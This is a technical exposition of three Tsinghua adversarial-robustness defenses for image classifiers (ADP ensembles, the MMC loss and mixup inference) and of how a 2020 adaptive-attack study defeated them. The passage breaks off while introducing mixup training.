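# Three Tsinghua defenses under adaptive attack: diverse ensembles, mixup inference and the Max-Mahalanobis center loss

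## The 2020 study of thirteen defenses and the terms it uses

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a machine-learning classifier gets it wrong. In image classification, where researchers have studied the problem most, the change is usually too small for a person to notice, but it can make a network label a photograph of a cat as a truck. Even networks that classify ordinary test images almost perfectly have this weakness. Researchers have proposed many defenses, but others soon defeated most of them with stronger attacks, and many of the defended networks turned out to be no harder to fool than undefended ones.

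Three of these defenses came from one group at Tsinghua University in Beijing, around Tianyu Pang and Jun Zhu. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (Pang, Xu et al., 2019), presented at ICML 2019, introduced adaptive diversity promoting (ADP). ADP adds a training term that makes the members of an ensemble, several networks whose predictions the system averages, differ in their predictions for the wrong classes. *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness* (Pang, Xu et al., 2019), published at ICLR 2020, proposed the Max-Mahalanobis center (MMC) loss, which pulls a network's internal features for each image towards a fixed point for its class. *Mixup Inference* (Pang, Xu and Zhu, 2019), also published at ICLR 2020, changed the prediction step to average a network's answers over blends of the input with other images. Pang, Kun Xu and Zhu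 co-wrote all three papers, and Chao Du and Ning Chen also co-wrote the first two.

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (NeurIPS 2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues re-tested thirteen published defenses, including these three, with an attack designed for each, and got past every one. Readers need to know many technical terms to follow the paper.

### What the attacker may do

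A claim that a network is robust means little without a threat model, which states what the attacker may do. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) define a threat model by the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. They argue that without one, either no experiment could contradict the claim or almost any experiment could.

An attacker may aim for any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong answer (a targeted attack). All thirteen defenses in the 2020 study claimed white-box robustness, meaning they should hold against someone who knows the network's architecture, its weights and the defense itself. This is the ordinary assumption in cryptography, where designers expect their algorithm to become public and keep only a small, replaceable key secret. Randomness that a defense draws afresh for each prediction can also count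 as a secret, because the attacker knows how the defense draws it but not what the next draw will be. This matters for mixup inference, which picks its blending images at random.

The relevant attacker capability here is the perturbation limit, epsilon ($\epsilon$), which is the largest change the attacker may make to any pixel. Image files usually store each color value of a pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, but papers rescale these values to run from 0 to 1 and give epsilon sometimes as a decimal and sometimes as a fraction of 255. The four epsilon values relevant to the Tsinghua defenses convert as follows.

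| Limit on the 0 to 1 scale | Same limit in steps of 0 to 255 | Where it comes up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | about 2.6 | the re-test of ADP |
| 0.02 | about 5.1 | a comparison in the ADP paper |
| 0.031 | about 7.9 | the re-test of the MMC loss |
| 8/255 (0.0314) | 8 | mixup inference, original test and re-test |

The last two limits are practically the same. The limit of 0.01 is less than a third as large, so accuracy measured there is weak evidence of how accurate a network would be at 8/255.

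Carlini and colleagues concede that a per-pixel limit is artificial, since a real attacker need not respect it. They argue that a network that fails under such small changes will almost certainly fail under realistic conditions too, although passing the test proves much less. They also say that anyone re-testing a defense should keep to the limit its creators chose, because a successful attack outside that limit may be useful to know about but doesn't refute the original claim. The 2020 study followed this rule for all thirteen defenses.

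### How an attack searches

A classifier gives each class a score, its logit, which can be any number. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ for $K$ classes into probabilities that sum to one, and the softmax cross-entropy loss looks only at the probability of the correct class $y$:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}, \qquad L = -\log p_y .$$

The loss $L$ is close to zero when the network gives the correct class a high probability, and it grows as that probability falls. Training adjusts the weights to lower $L$, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to raise it.

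The standard way to do so is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the reference attack. It starts from a random point within the limit around the original image $x$ and repeats one update:

$$x_{i+1} = \text{Proj}\big(x_i + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_{x_i} L(x_i, y))\big).$$

The gradient $\nabla_{x_i} L$ shows, for each pixel, whether making it brighter or darker would raise the loss. The attack uses only the gradient's sign, so every pixel moves by the same step size $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss, regardless of how strongly it affects the loss. The projection then clips any pixel that has moved more than epsilon from its original value. The older basic iterative method takes the same steps but starts from the unaltered image.

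Whether PGD works depends partly on its step size and number of iterations, which have to be chosen together. Ten steps of one tenth of epsilon can move a pixel by at most epsilon, and only if the gradient points the same way at every step, so a pixel that starts at one edge of its allowed range can never reach the other edge. Steps that are too large overshoot. An attack with too few iterations needs more, until it converges and its result stops changing. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, used 100 to 10,000 iterations for this reason.

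The third setting is the number of restarts, which are repeat runs on the same image from different random starting points. Mądry and colleagues found some evidence that restarts hardly matter. They ran PGD from 100,000 starting points on each of several images and found many distinct local maxima with nearly the same loss, and they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD. But they tested only ordinary networks and networks trained against PGD, so the result may not hold for a network with an unusual defense. Tramèr and colleagues report that repeating an attack can raise its success by 10% or more.

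An image counts as robust only if it survives every attempt, so repeating an attack can lower robust accuracy but never raise it. For the same reason, the multi-targeted attack aims at each wrong class in turn and keeps any success. Another defense in the study was an ensemble that borrowed the idea of error-correcting codes. The paper that introduced it reported 57% accuracy at a limit of 0.031. A repaired loss function brought that below 20%. Tramèr and colleagues then aimed at each of the nine wrong classes, using five random starts for each, accepted any intermediate image that fooled the ensemble, and brought accuracy below 5%.

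Every published robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy unless a mathematical proof backs it. One good attack is enough to refute a defense, so a defender has to show that no attack works.

### Adversarial training

Mądry and colleagues also turned PGD into a defense. Adversarial training looks for weights $\theta$ that do well on the worst permitted version of each image:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big].$$

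The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training. The trainer runs PGD on each batch of images against the current network, then updates the weights on the altered images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes that all three Tsinghua papers use, the resulting network kept 46% accuracy under white-box attack. Athalye and colleagues attacked this method again at a limit of 0.031 and could not reduce its accuracy below 47%, while most of the other defenses they attacked collapsed.

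So adversarial training became the standard for comparison, but it has two drawbacks, both of which Pang and colleagues name in the MMC paper. Running an attack at every training step multiplies the computation, and accuracy on unaltered images falls below the roughly 95% that a conventionally trained network of the period reaches on CIFAR-10. These drawbacks make a defense that needs little extra computation and keeps clean accuracy high appealing.

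### Gradient masking

PGD needs useful gradients to find adversarial examples. Gradient masking occurs when a network looks robust because its gradients are useless to the attack, although adversarial examples still exist within the perturbation limit. A clear case in the 2020 study is k-winners-take-all, a defense that keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero. Tramèr and colleagues plotted its loss around clean images and found plateaus with sudden jumps between them, so a gradient taken on a plateau doesn't help predict the next jump. They averaged over 20,000 small random perturbations to recover a usable direction. Under this attack, the version that the defenders had combined with adversarial training dropped from a claimed 50.0% accuracy under attack to 0.16%, far below what adversarial training achieves alone.

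Athalye and colleagues give a list of warning signs, each of them a result that a properly working attack shouldn't produce:

- A single large step beats many small ones.
- An attacker without access to the weights beats one who has them.
- Some images survive even when the limit is large enough to permit any change at all.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where PGD finds none.
- Raising the limit does not raise the success rate.

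They acknowledge that the signs don't catch every case, and they distinguish several causes. Some defenses include an operation that has no useful derivative or is numerically unstable. Others run so many computations in sequence that the gradient vanishes or explodes. Still others make a random choice for each prediction, so a gradient computed for one draw may be misleading for the next. To deal with this randomness, attackers usually average the gradient over many draws at each step.

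The loss can make even a deterministic network hard to attack with gradients. When the correct logit is far above the others, $p_y$ is almost exactly one and the cross-entropy loss is almost flat. According to Tramèr and colleagues, its gradient can be as large as 1 when the network's prediction is uncertain and $10^{-5}$ or smaller when it is confident. Taking the sign in the PGD update compensates for a small gradient, but not for one that has been rounded to zero.

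### Oblivious and adaptive attacks

An oblivious attack ignores the defense. The attacker computes adversarial examples against the undefended network and then presents them to the defended one. An adaptive attack uses everything the attacker knows about the particular defense. Carlini and colleagues say that surviving an oblivious attacker, which they call "zero-knowledge", is "an absolute bare-minimum" and no evidence that a defense will survive further attacks. They add that Carlini and Wagner, whose 2017 paper included such an attacker to show that some defenses failed even against it, regretted not making this clear and discouraged others from citing the paper in support of the setting. Pang and colleagues cite that paper for the oblivious adversary in their mixup inference experiments, though they also test against adaptive attacks.

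Adaptive evaluation was already the norm when the Tsinghua papers came out. Athalye and colleagues had examined nine defenses from ICLR 2018 that claimed white-box robustness without a formal proof. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly. Carlini and colleagues followed with a checklist in 2019, which both the MMC and mixup inference papers cite. People still use the checklist. For example, *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) cites its advice before running AutoAttack, a standard automated set of attacks.

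According to the 2020 study, the share of defense papers with adaptive tests rose from near zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and "nearly all" by 2020. The last figure looks too high, since the study found no adaptive analysis in four of its own thirteen papers, including the MMC paper. The MMC paper, however, describes modifying its attacks to be adaptive and claims robustness under "strong adaptive attacks". The disagreement is partly over what "adaptive" means. The study reports that many defenders reused an attack that had been adaptive against an earlier defense without working out what would work against their own.

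### The design of the 2020 study

Tramèr and colleagues chose defenses that had been accepted at ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS, which showed that independent reviewers had found them sound, and that clearly illustrated some concept. Where two defenses shared an idea or seemed likely to fail in the same way, they took only one. The MMC loss represented defenses that replace the training loss, ADP represented ensembles, and mixup inference represented defenses that randomize the prediction. They report that they published every evaluation they had selected at the start, including those of some defenses that turned out to fail in the same way. The failure of all thirteen is therefore striking, but the sample wasn't random, so the result isn't an estimate of how often published defenses fail.

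For each defense, the researchers read the paper for signs that the original tests had been too weak, studied the defenders' source code (public or available on request in all thirteen cases), wrote down hypotheses, and then built an attack and revised it as they learned more. For ADP and mixup inference, they attacked the code that the Tsinghua group had released, so a faulty reimplementation could not explain the results. They also published their own attack code and described their steps in order, because earlier papers of this kind had shown only the final successful attack, not how it was found.

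Before publication, Tramèr and his coauthors contacted the developers of all thirteen defenses and offered to share code or adversarial examples. Those of twelve defenses replied and confirmed that the evaluations were accurate. The study doesn't name the one whose developers didn't reply, but the Tsinghua group must have confirmed the results for at least two of its three.

Tramèr and colleagues aimed to show that the original evaluations had overstated robustness, so they did not try to reduce every defense to 0% accuracy, and for some they stopped well short of it. They also do not claim that the underlying techniques "hold no merit whatsoever". They think some version of these might help, but that anyone who says so must support it with a strong adaptive evaluation. They add in a footnote that most of the thirteen defenses did not improve robustness even partially. They also warn against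 reusing their attacks as templates, because for any given attack someone can build a weak defense that happens to stop it.

### The themes that concern the Tsinghua papers

The study groups its attacks under six recurring themes, in addition to a general preference for simplicity. Three of the six themes apply to the Tsinghua defenses.

The theme for mixup inference is to attack the whole defense. If every operation between the input and the final prediction has a usable derivative, the attacker should compute the gradient through all of them, including any processing the defense applies to the image. Blending two images is a weighted sum, so the gradient can pass through it.

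The main theme for the MMC loss is to change the objective. An attacker can maximize or minimize whatever quantity best tracks success, regardless of which loss the defender trained with or tested against. A network trained with the MMC loss assigns an image to the class whose center is nearest to the image's features, so the attacker can directly minimize the distance to a wrong center, one class at a time.

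The remaining theme, which the study applies to both the MMC loss and ADP, is that the attacker should run the optimizer until it converges, repeat the attack, and try a different kind of search if it stalls. Close variants of PGD don't count as different searches, because where one fails the others probably will too. This was the only theme the study needed for ADP. ADP changes only the training objective, and at prediction time the ensemble averages the outputs of ordinary networks. Tramèr and colleagues saw nothing in it that should mask gradients, so they suspected the settings of the original attacks.

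## ADP: an ensemble trained to disagree about the wrong classes

An image altered to fool one network often fools another. This transfer limits how much an ensemble helps against adversarial examples, even though the attacker has to fool the average of several networks. Pang and colleagues trace part of the problem to the usual way of training ensembles. Each member minimizes its own cross-entropy loss independently, and networks that learn the same task from the same images tend to end up with similar features. ADP trains all members together, so its extra loss term can depend on all of their predictions.

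Earlier research usually called an ensemble diverse if its members misclassified different images. That suits weak classifiers, but a modern network classifies almost all of its training images correctly, and pushing such networks to make different mistakes would greatly reduce their accuracy. Pang and colleagues instead compare only the probabilities that members give to the wrong classes. To succeed, an attacker must make one of these classes the most probable.

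### The diversity measure and the loss

Take an ensemble of $M$ networks and a task with $K$ classes. For an image whose true class is $y$, member $m$ outputs a vector of probabilities $p^{(m)}$. Deleting the entry for $y$ leaves $K-1$ numbers, and rescaling these to length one gives a vector $v_m$. This vector shows how the member divides its remaining probability among the wrong classes, but no longer how much probability remained. The ensemble's diversity on that image is a determinant:

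$$D = \det(V^\top V), \qquad V = (v_1, \dots, v_M).$$

Each entry of $V^\top V$ is the cosine of the angle between two members' vectors. With two members and a cosine of $c$, the determinant $D$ is $1 - c^2$. It is 0 if the members divide their remaining probability identically, 0.19 if the cosine is 0.9, and 1 if the vectors are orthogonal. Because probabilities can't be negative, orthogonal vectors mean that the members never put weight on the same wrong class. With more members, $D$ is the square of the volume that the vectors span, so it is 0 if any two vectors coincide, no matter what the other members predict.

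$D$ is also 0 whenever the ensemble has more than $K-1$ members, because the vectors have only $K-1$ entries and can't all be linearly independent. On CIFAR-10, that limits the ensemble to nine members. Pang and colleagues timed a twenty-member ensemble there, but its diversity is always 0, so the run can show how ADP affects training time but not whether the method works. ADP increased the time per pass through the data only slightly, from 692 to 744 seconds with twenty members and from 204 to 227 seconds with five.

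The loss for one image subtracts two quantities from the sum of the members' cross-entropy losses:

$$L_{\text{ADP}} = -\sum_{m=1}^{M} \log p^{(m)}_y \; - \; \alpha\, H(\bar p) \; - \; \beta \log D, \qquad \bar p = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p^{(m)}.$$

Here $\bar p$ is the ensemble's prediction, and $H(\bar p) = -\sum_k \bar p_k \log \bar p_k$ is its entropy, which is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when the probability is spread evenly. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ scale the two added terms, and the main experiments use $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 0.5$.

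Pang and colleagues also consider a more familiar measure of disagreement, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the members' predictions. They prove that a loss with this term has no optimum in which all probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1, and warn that the term can outweigh the cross-entropy, so that a wrong prediction gets a low loss.

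### Why the entropy term is necessary

The diversity term isn't useful on its own. By Theorem 1, when $\alpha = 0$ the best solution for every member is to put probability 1 on the true class, whatever the value of $\beta$. This is because $v_m$ is rescaled, so a member that gives the true class 0.999 has the same $v_m$ as one that gives it 0.59 if they divide the remainder in the same proportions. $D$ therefore depends only on the angles between the vectors, and the cross-entropy alone determines how much probability goes to the wrong classes, which it drives to zero. The members approach this solution without reaching it, since at probability 1 the wrong-class vector is all zeros and has no direction.

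Theorem 2 covers the opposite case, entropy without diversity ($\beta = 0$). All members then give the true class the same probability $p$, the ensemble's average spreads the remainder evenly over the wrong classes, and $p$ satisfies

$$\frac{1}{p} = \frac{\alpha}{M} \log \frac{(K-1)\,p}{1-p}.$$

The left side is the rate at which one member's cross-entropy falls as $p$ rises. The right side is the rate at which the entropy term gets worse, divided by the number of members. The effect is close to label smoothing, a common training technique in which the target for the true class is, say, 0.9 and the other classes share the remaining 0.1. In Pang and colleagues' example with five networks and 1,000 classes, $\alpha \approx 0.61$ corresponds to $p = 0.9$.

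For the wrong classes, Theorem 2 fixes only the ensemble's average prediction. As Pang and colleagues put it on their conference poster, the entropy part "leaves degrees of freedom" in the individual predictions, which the diversity term can then determine. By Corollary 1, if $K-1$ is divisible by $M$, the optimum divides the wrong classes into $M$ equal groups, one per member. Each member spreads its remaining probability evenly over its own group and gives zero to the other wrong classes. The groups can differ between images, even within the same class, hence the "adaptive" in the name.

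The main CIFAR-10 ensemble has three members, so the nine wrong classes divide into three groups of three. With $\alpha = 2$, the equation becomes $1/p = \tfrac{2}{3}\log\frac{9p}{1-p}$, which gives $p \approx 0.588$ (calculated here, not taken from the ADP paper). Each member splits the remaining 0.412 equally among its three wrong classes, giving each about 0.137.

| | True class | Wrong classes 1 to 3 | Wrong classes 4 to 6 | Wrong classes 7 to 9 |
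|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0.588 | 0.137 each | 0 | 0 |
| Member 2 | 0.588 | 0 | 0.137 each | 0 |
| Member 3 | 0.588 | 0 | 0 | 0.137 each |
| Ensemble average | 0.588 | 0.046 each | 0.046 each | 0.046 each |

If all three members instead gave 0.046 to every wrong class, the average, the cross-entropy and the entropy would not change, but $D$ would be 0 instead of 1. The diversity term can therefore make the members' wrong-class predictions differ without affecting the other loss terms. The training target is also much less confident than with ordinary label smoothing, giving the true class 0.59 instead of about 0.9.

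### From diversity to robustness

The argument for robustness is that if members put their remaining probability on different wrong classes, an adversarial example that pushes one member towards some class should fail to push the others towards it. Adversarial examples should then transfer poorly between members, which should make the ensemble harder to fool.

No theorem covers either step. The theorems describe which outputs minimize the loss on a training image, assuming each network can represent any function. They don't apply to the outputs on the slightly altered images an attacker would use. Two networks could divide their remaining probability differently on the clean image, and their outputs could still change in the same direction when someone perturbs it.

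Lowering the members' confidence also makes the vote easier to overturn. Suppose an attacker makes member 1 certain of one of its own wrong classes while members 2 and 3 stay as in the table. The average is then 0.333 for the wrong class and 0.392 for the true one, so the ensemble still predicts the true class, but only narrowly. If three ordinary members were each certain of the true class and one was fooled in the same way, the average would be 0.667 for the true class and 0.333 for the wrong one. One fooled member therefore does more damage in an ADP ensemble, and the defense depends more on the other members' predictions not changing.

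Pang and colleagues support the first step with an experiment. They generated adversarial examples against each of the three networks, using PGD and a variant of it with momentum and a perturbation limit of 0.05, and measured how often these fooled each of the other two. The examples transferred much less between ADP members than between members of an ordinary ensemble, whether the attack aimed at any wrong class or a particular one.

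This is evidence about an attacker who targets one member and hopes the same perturbation fools the others. A white-box attacker has no reason to do this, since the ensemble's average is differentiable and the attacker can search directly for a perturbation that fools all members at once. Poor transfer makes an attack on one member less likely to find such a perturbation by accident, but it doesn't show that such perturbations are rare.

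### The reported results

On clean CIFAR-10 images, ADP made each of the three ResNet-20 networks (small, standard image classifiers with 20 layers) slightly less accurate but left the ensemble about as accurate as before. The members' error rates were 8.3–8.7% with ordinary training and 9.3–9.9% with ADP, while the ensemble's error rate went from 6.78% to 6.56%. The 0.22-point difference is 22 images out of 10,000, too few to count as an improvement, but the result supports the claim that ADP doesn't reduce the ensemble's accuracy on clean images. The 2020 study doesn't dispute this.

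The robustness results looked much more impressive. The table below gives the percent accuracy of three-member ensembles under attack on CIFAR-10. FGSM takes a single step as large as the limit allows. BIM is the basic iterative method, and MIM is BIM with momentum.

| Attack and limit | Ordinary training | Entropy term only ($\alpha=2$, $\beta=0$) | Full ADP ($\alpha=2$, $\beta=0.5$) |
|---|---|---|---|
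| FGSM, 0.02 | 36.5 | 57.4 | 61.7 |
| PGD, 0.01 | 23.4 | 43.2 | 48.4 |
| PGD, 0.02 | 6.6 | 26.8 | 30.4 |
| BIM, 0.01 | 18.5 | 44.0 | 46.6 |
| BIM, 0.02 | 6.1 | 28.2 | 31.0 |
| MIM, 0.01 | 23.8 | 49.6 | 52.1 |
| MIM, 0.02 | 7.4 | 32.3 | 35.9 |

ADP raises accuracy under PGD at a limit of 0.01 from 23.4% to 48.4%, and the entropy term accounts for about 20 of those 25 points. This doesn't quite separate the effect of smoothing from that of diversity, because Pang and colleagues found that the entropy term alone produces far more diversity than ordinary training does. They explain this by the freedom that Theorem 2 leaves, because when the wrong-class probabilities are no longer forced to zero, the members are unlikely to divide them identically.

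The gains were smaller elsewhere. On CIFAR-100, accuracy under PGD at 0.01 rose from 11.7% to 18.3%. Pang and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to the wrong-class probabilities, which shrink as the number of classes grows and become numerically awkward to train on. With five members on CIFAR-10, ADP raised accuracy under the same attack from 37.4% to 44.2%, even though nine wrong classes don't divide evenly among five members. They take this as a sign that divisibility hardly matters in practice. But the two extra members raised the ordinary ensemble's accuracy by 14 points and lowered the ADP ensemble's by 4, which is not what one would expect if disagreement between members were making the ensemble robust.

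Pang and colleagues also ran two attacks, for 1,000 iterations each, that search for the smallest successful perturbation without a fixed limit on its size. Under the Carlini and Wagner attack, ADP's advantage was between 7 and 10 points, depending on how heavily the attack weighted success against size. Under the elastic-net attack, a close variant, the advantage was up to 50 points (67.3% against 17.5%). Tramèr and colleagues consider 1,000 iterations rather few for these attacks, because both use some of them to tune an internal constant.

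### Two odd results

Before running any experiments, Tramèr and colleagues noticed two oddities in these numbers. One was that ADP appeared to beat adversarial training, at 30.4% against 27.8% for a limit of 0.02. They thought this unlikely because ADP does not train on adversarial examples.

The comparison is not like for like, however. In the ADP paper's tables, 30.4% is ADP's accuracy under PGD, while 27.8% is the adversarially trained ensemble's accuracy under BIM. The matching figures are these:

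| Attack and limit | ADP alone | Adversarial training with PGD |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 0.02 | 30.4 | 32.8 |
| BIM, 0.02 | 31.0 | 27.8 |
| MIM, 0.02 | 35.9 | 32.7 |
| FGSM, 0.04 | 46.2 | 43.2 |

So adversarial training does better under PGD, and ADP does better under the other three attacks. The warning sign is weaker than the study makes it out to be, but it's still there. Pang and colleagues also trained the adversarially trained ensemble themselves, on an equal mix of clean and adversarial images with a perturbation limit drawn at random between 0.01 and 0.05. Tramèr and colleagues call this ensemble state of the art, which seems too strong.

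The other oddity was that BIM tended to do more damage than PGD, although the two differ only in where they start. On the ordinary three-member ensemble at 0.01, BIM left 18.5% accuracy and PGD left 23.4%. Since this happened with an undefended ensemble too, ADP can't be the cause. This suggests the cause was the attack settings, which were ten steps of one tenth of the limit for all three iterative methods.

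### What ten steps can reach

With those settings, PGD can move a pixel by at most $\epsilon$ in total, but the allowed range is $2\epsilon$ wide, so how far the attack gets depends on its random starting point. Suppose the loss rises when a particular pixel gets brighter, so the attack should bring that pixel to the top of its range. If the pixel starts above its original value, ten steps are enough. If it starts below, it falls short of the top by the distance it started below. A pixel that starts $0.6\epsilon$ below its original value can get no higher than $0.4\epsilon$ above it.

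Half of all pixels start on the wrong side of the box, and they end an average of $0.5\epsilon$ short of the useful edge even if the gradient has the same sign at all ten steps. Averaged over all pixels, PGD can therefore reach only $0.75\epsilon$ in the useful direction, or 0.0075 with a limit of 0.01. BIM starts in the middle of the box, so every pixel can just reach the edge if the gradient never changes sign. This probably explains much of BIM's advantage, but not all of it, since PGD did more damage than BIM on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits where the limits were ten times as large.

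Steps three times as large would carry a pixel across the whole box in seven steps and leave three for corrections.

### The attack, step by step

Tramèr and colleagues attacked the strongest CIFAR-10 ensemble ($\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 0.5$) and limited perturbations to 0.01. They changed the original PGD attack a little at a time. On the images where PGD failed, they used a different kind of attack by Wieland Brendel, Matthias Bethge and others.

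| Attack at limit 0.01 | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| PGD as in the ADP paper, ten steps of 0.001 | 48% |
| Step size tripled | 26% |
| 50 iterations | 20% |
| 250 iterations | 10% |
| 250 iterations, three attempts per image | 7% |
| Brendel and Bethge attack, 20 steps | 5% |
| The same, repeated on the remaining images | 0% |

Changing one number in the attack removed 22 of ADP's 48 points of accuracy, which brought it close to the 23.4% that the ordinary ensemble had kept under the original attack. The ordinary ensemble would presumably have lost accuracy under the better attack too, but the study doesn't report that figure, so its results don't show how the gap between the two ensembles shrank as the attack improved. By the end ADP had no advantage left, since its accuracy was 0% and no ensemble can do worse.

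With the larger steps, a pixel could already cross the box within ten iterations, but increasing the iterations from 50 to 250 still gained the attack another 16 points. This means the best direction kept changing during the attack, so the distance a pixel could move wasn't the only problem. Going beyond 250 iterations made no difference, so PGD had converged by then, though making three attempts from different starting points still helped.

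None of this required a new loss function or any knowledge specific to ADP. In the study's terms, the attack was adaptive only in that the researchers tuned its settings to this defense and checked that it had converged. PGD with larger steps, more iterations and restarts was available to any defender in 2019, and it was enough to cut accuracy to 7%. Tramèr and colleagues acknowledge that the Brendel and Bethge attack was not available to ADP's developers, because it came out after the ADP paper.

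### The Brendel and Bethge attack

PGD starts near the clean image and moves outwards to find an image that the classifier gets wrong. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (Brendel, Rauber et al., 2019) introduced an attack that instead starts from an image the classifier already gets wrong, possibly very far from the clean one, and moves back towards the clean image along the decision boundary, where the true class and a wrong class have equal scores.

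To find the boundary, the attack first searches along the straight line between the clean image and the starting point, halving the interval up to ten times. From there each iteration solves a small optimization problem. With $x$ the clean image, $\tilde x$ the current point and $\delta$ the next step, it is, for a per-pixel limit,

$$\min_{\delta} \; \|x - \tilde x - \delta\|_\infty \quad \text{subject to} \quad 0 \le \tilde x + \delta \le 1, \quad b^\top \delta = c, \quad \|\delta\|_2^2 \le r.$$

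The objective is to get as close as possible to the clean image. The first constraint keeps every pixel valid. In the second, $b$ is the gradient of the true class's score minus the wrong class's score, which makes it perpendicular to the boundary, and $c$ is set so that the new point is on the boundary if the boundary is locally flat. The third keeps the step within a trust region of size $r$, where the flat approximation is reasonable. Only $r$ needs tuning.

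The method also uses gradients, but it computes them on the decision boundary, where two classes are tied. The loss may be almost flat near a clean image, so the gradient of the difference between the tied classes is much more likely to be informative. Because the attack looks for the smallest successful perturbation, the attacker doesn't have to fix a limit beforehand. An image counts as robust at a limit of 0.01 if the closest adversarial example the attack finds is further away than that.

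Brendel and colleagues tested it on six models with 1,000 images each, after tuning the competing attacks over a wide range of settings. When any wrong class counted as a success, it lowered accuracy by 0.1 to 14 points more than PGD did. The smallest difference was on the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, where accuracy was 57.0% under the new attack and 57.1% under PGD. The largest was on an undefended ImageNet network, at 37.0% against 51.0%. A large difference between the two attacks is therefore not enough to show that a defense masks gradients, since it can also appear on an undefended network.

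Against the ADP ensemble, Tramèr and colleagues ran 20 steps of the boundary attack from starting points made with PGD at a limit of 0.15, fifteen times the limit under test. The boundary attack contributed only the last 7 points of the final result, but it showed that PGD had missed adversarial examples for the images that survived three runs of 250 iterations.

### Why the short attack did so badly

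*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) introduces automatic checks for the ways a gradient attack can fail and applies them to several defenses with known evaluation problems, including ADP. Nicholas Carlini worked on both this paper and the 2020 study, so it isn't fully independent confirmation.

One check looks for a noisy loss by sampling 100 points very close to an image and measuring how much the loss varies among them, relative to its value at the image. For ADP the average variation was 0.00014, far below the alarm threshold of 0.1. For k-winners-take-all, a jagged-loss defense that the 2020 study also broke, it was 0.41. ADP's low variation agrees with Tramèr and colleagues' view that nothing in ADP should mask gradients.

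Another check tests whether the attack was still making progress when it stopped. It divides the improvement over the last ten iterations by the improvement over the whole attack and raises an alarm if the result is 1% or more. For ADP it raised the alarm on all of the images, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because the attack had only ten iterations. The last ten are therefore the entire attack, and the ratio is 1 for any image on which the loss improved at all, even if the attack had converged.

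Pintor and colleagues got better evidence by running the attack for longer. With 100 iterations, accuracy fell from 48% to 0%. Two versions of APGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size, also reached 0%. These results cover only 100 images and use a limit of 0.031, about three times the limit in the 2020 study. The 48% starting point is puzzling. It nearly matches the 48.4% that Pang and colleagues reported at 0.01, but their ten-step attack had already cut accuracy to 30.4% at 0.02, and a larger limit should reduce it further. A sample of 100 images can be off by ten points or so, which isn't enough to explain the gap, so the short attack in the replication was probably weaker than the original in some way that Pintor and colleagues don't describe.

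The attack's failure to converge explains why the reported accuracy was too high, but not why the same ten steps did so much more damage to the ordinary ensemble than to the ADP one. Neither re-evaluation addresses this. One conjecture is that the members' differing predictions make their gradients point towards different wrong classes. The gradients would then partly cancel in the average, and the attack would change direction often before settling on one class. If so, ADP slows an attack without stopping it, which fits the attack's steady gains from 50 and then 250 iterations.

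Another possibility is that most of ADP's advantage comes from the entropy term, which keeps the members' confidence low, and that disagreement between them matters little. The five-member result fits this better. The equation in Theorem 2 contains $\alpha/M$, so going from three members to five with $\alpha = 2$ raises the target probability for the true class from 0.59 to about 0.75. With this milder smoothing, ADP's advantage under PGD shrank from 25 points to 7. One could test the first idea by counting how often each pixel's gradient changes sign during an attack on each ensemble, and the second by training a single network with the same degree of label smoothing.

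The 0% result applies to the ensemble that Pang and colleagues trained only on clean images. ADP also appears in combination with adversarial training, in later experiments by other groups, and in the Tsinghua group's own benchmark.

### Diversity as a detector

The ADP paper also proposes using the diversity $D$ to detect adversarial examples and reject them, because Pang and colleagues acknowledge that no defense, including theirs, prevents misclassification when perturbations are large enough. They computed $D$ for 1,000 clean CIFAR-10 test images and 1,000 adversarial examples, with perturbations so large that the ensemble misclassified nearly all of the latter, and found that it separated the two groups well. The 2020 study didn't test this use of $D$.

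The attacks in that experiment were the standard ones, which try to change the predicted class and ignore $D$. An attacker who knows about the detector can do better by including $D$ in the attack's objective, since $D$ is a differentiable function of the members' outputs. Tramèr and colleagues also describe a method that worked against several other detectors, in which the attacker chooses a clean image from another class and perturbs the original until the network's internal features match those of the chosen image. If this works on every member of an ADP ensemble at once, the perturbed image will have roughly the same diversity as a clean one, and the detector won't be able to distinguish them. Whether it works within a reasonable perturbation limit is an open question, but the published evidence for the detector covers only attackers who don't know about it.

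## Mixup inference: blending each input with other images

While ADP changes only how an ensemble is trained, mixup inference changes how a single trained network classifies an image. Pang and colleagues designed mixup inference for networks trained with mixup, a technique that other researchers had introduced mainly to improve accuracy on ordinary images.

### Mixup training

Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, proposed training a network on blends of images instead of the images themselves. At each step the trainer draws two training images $x_i$ and $x_j$ at random, with labels $y_i$ and $y_j$ written as vectors that have a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. The same ratio $\lambda$ then mixes both the images and the labels:

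$$\tilde x = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda) x_j, \qquad \tilde y = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda) y_j .$$

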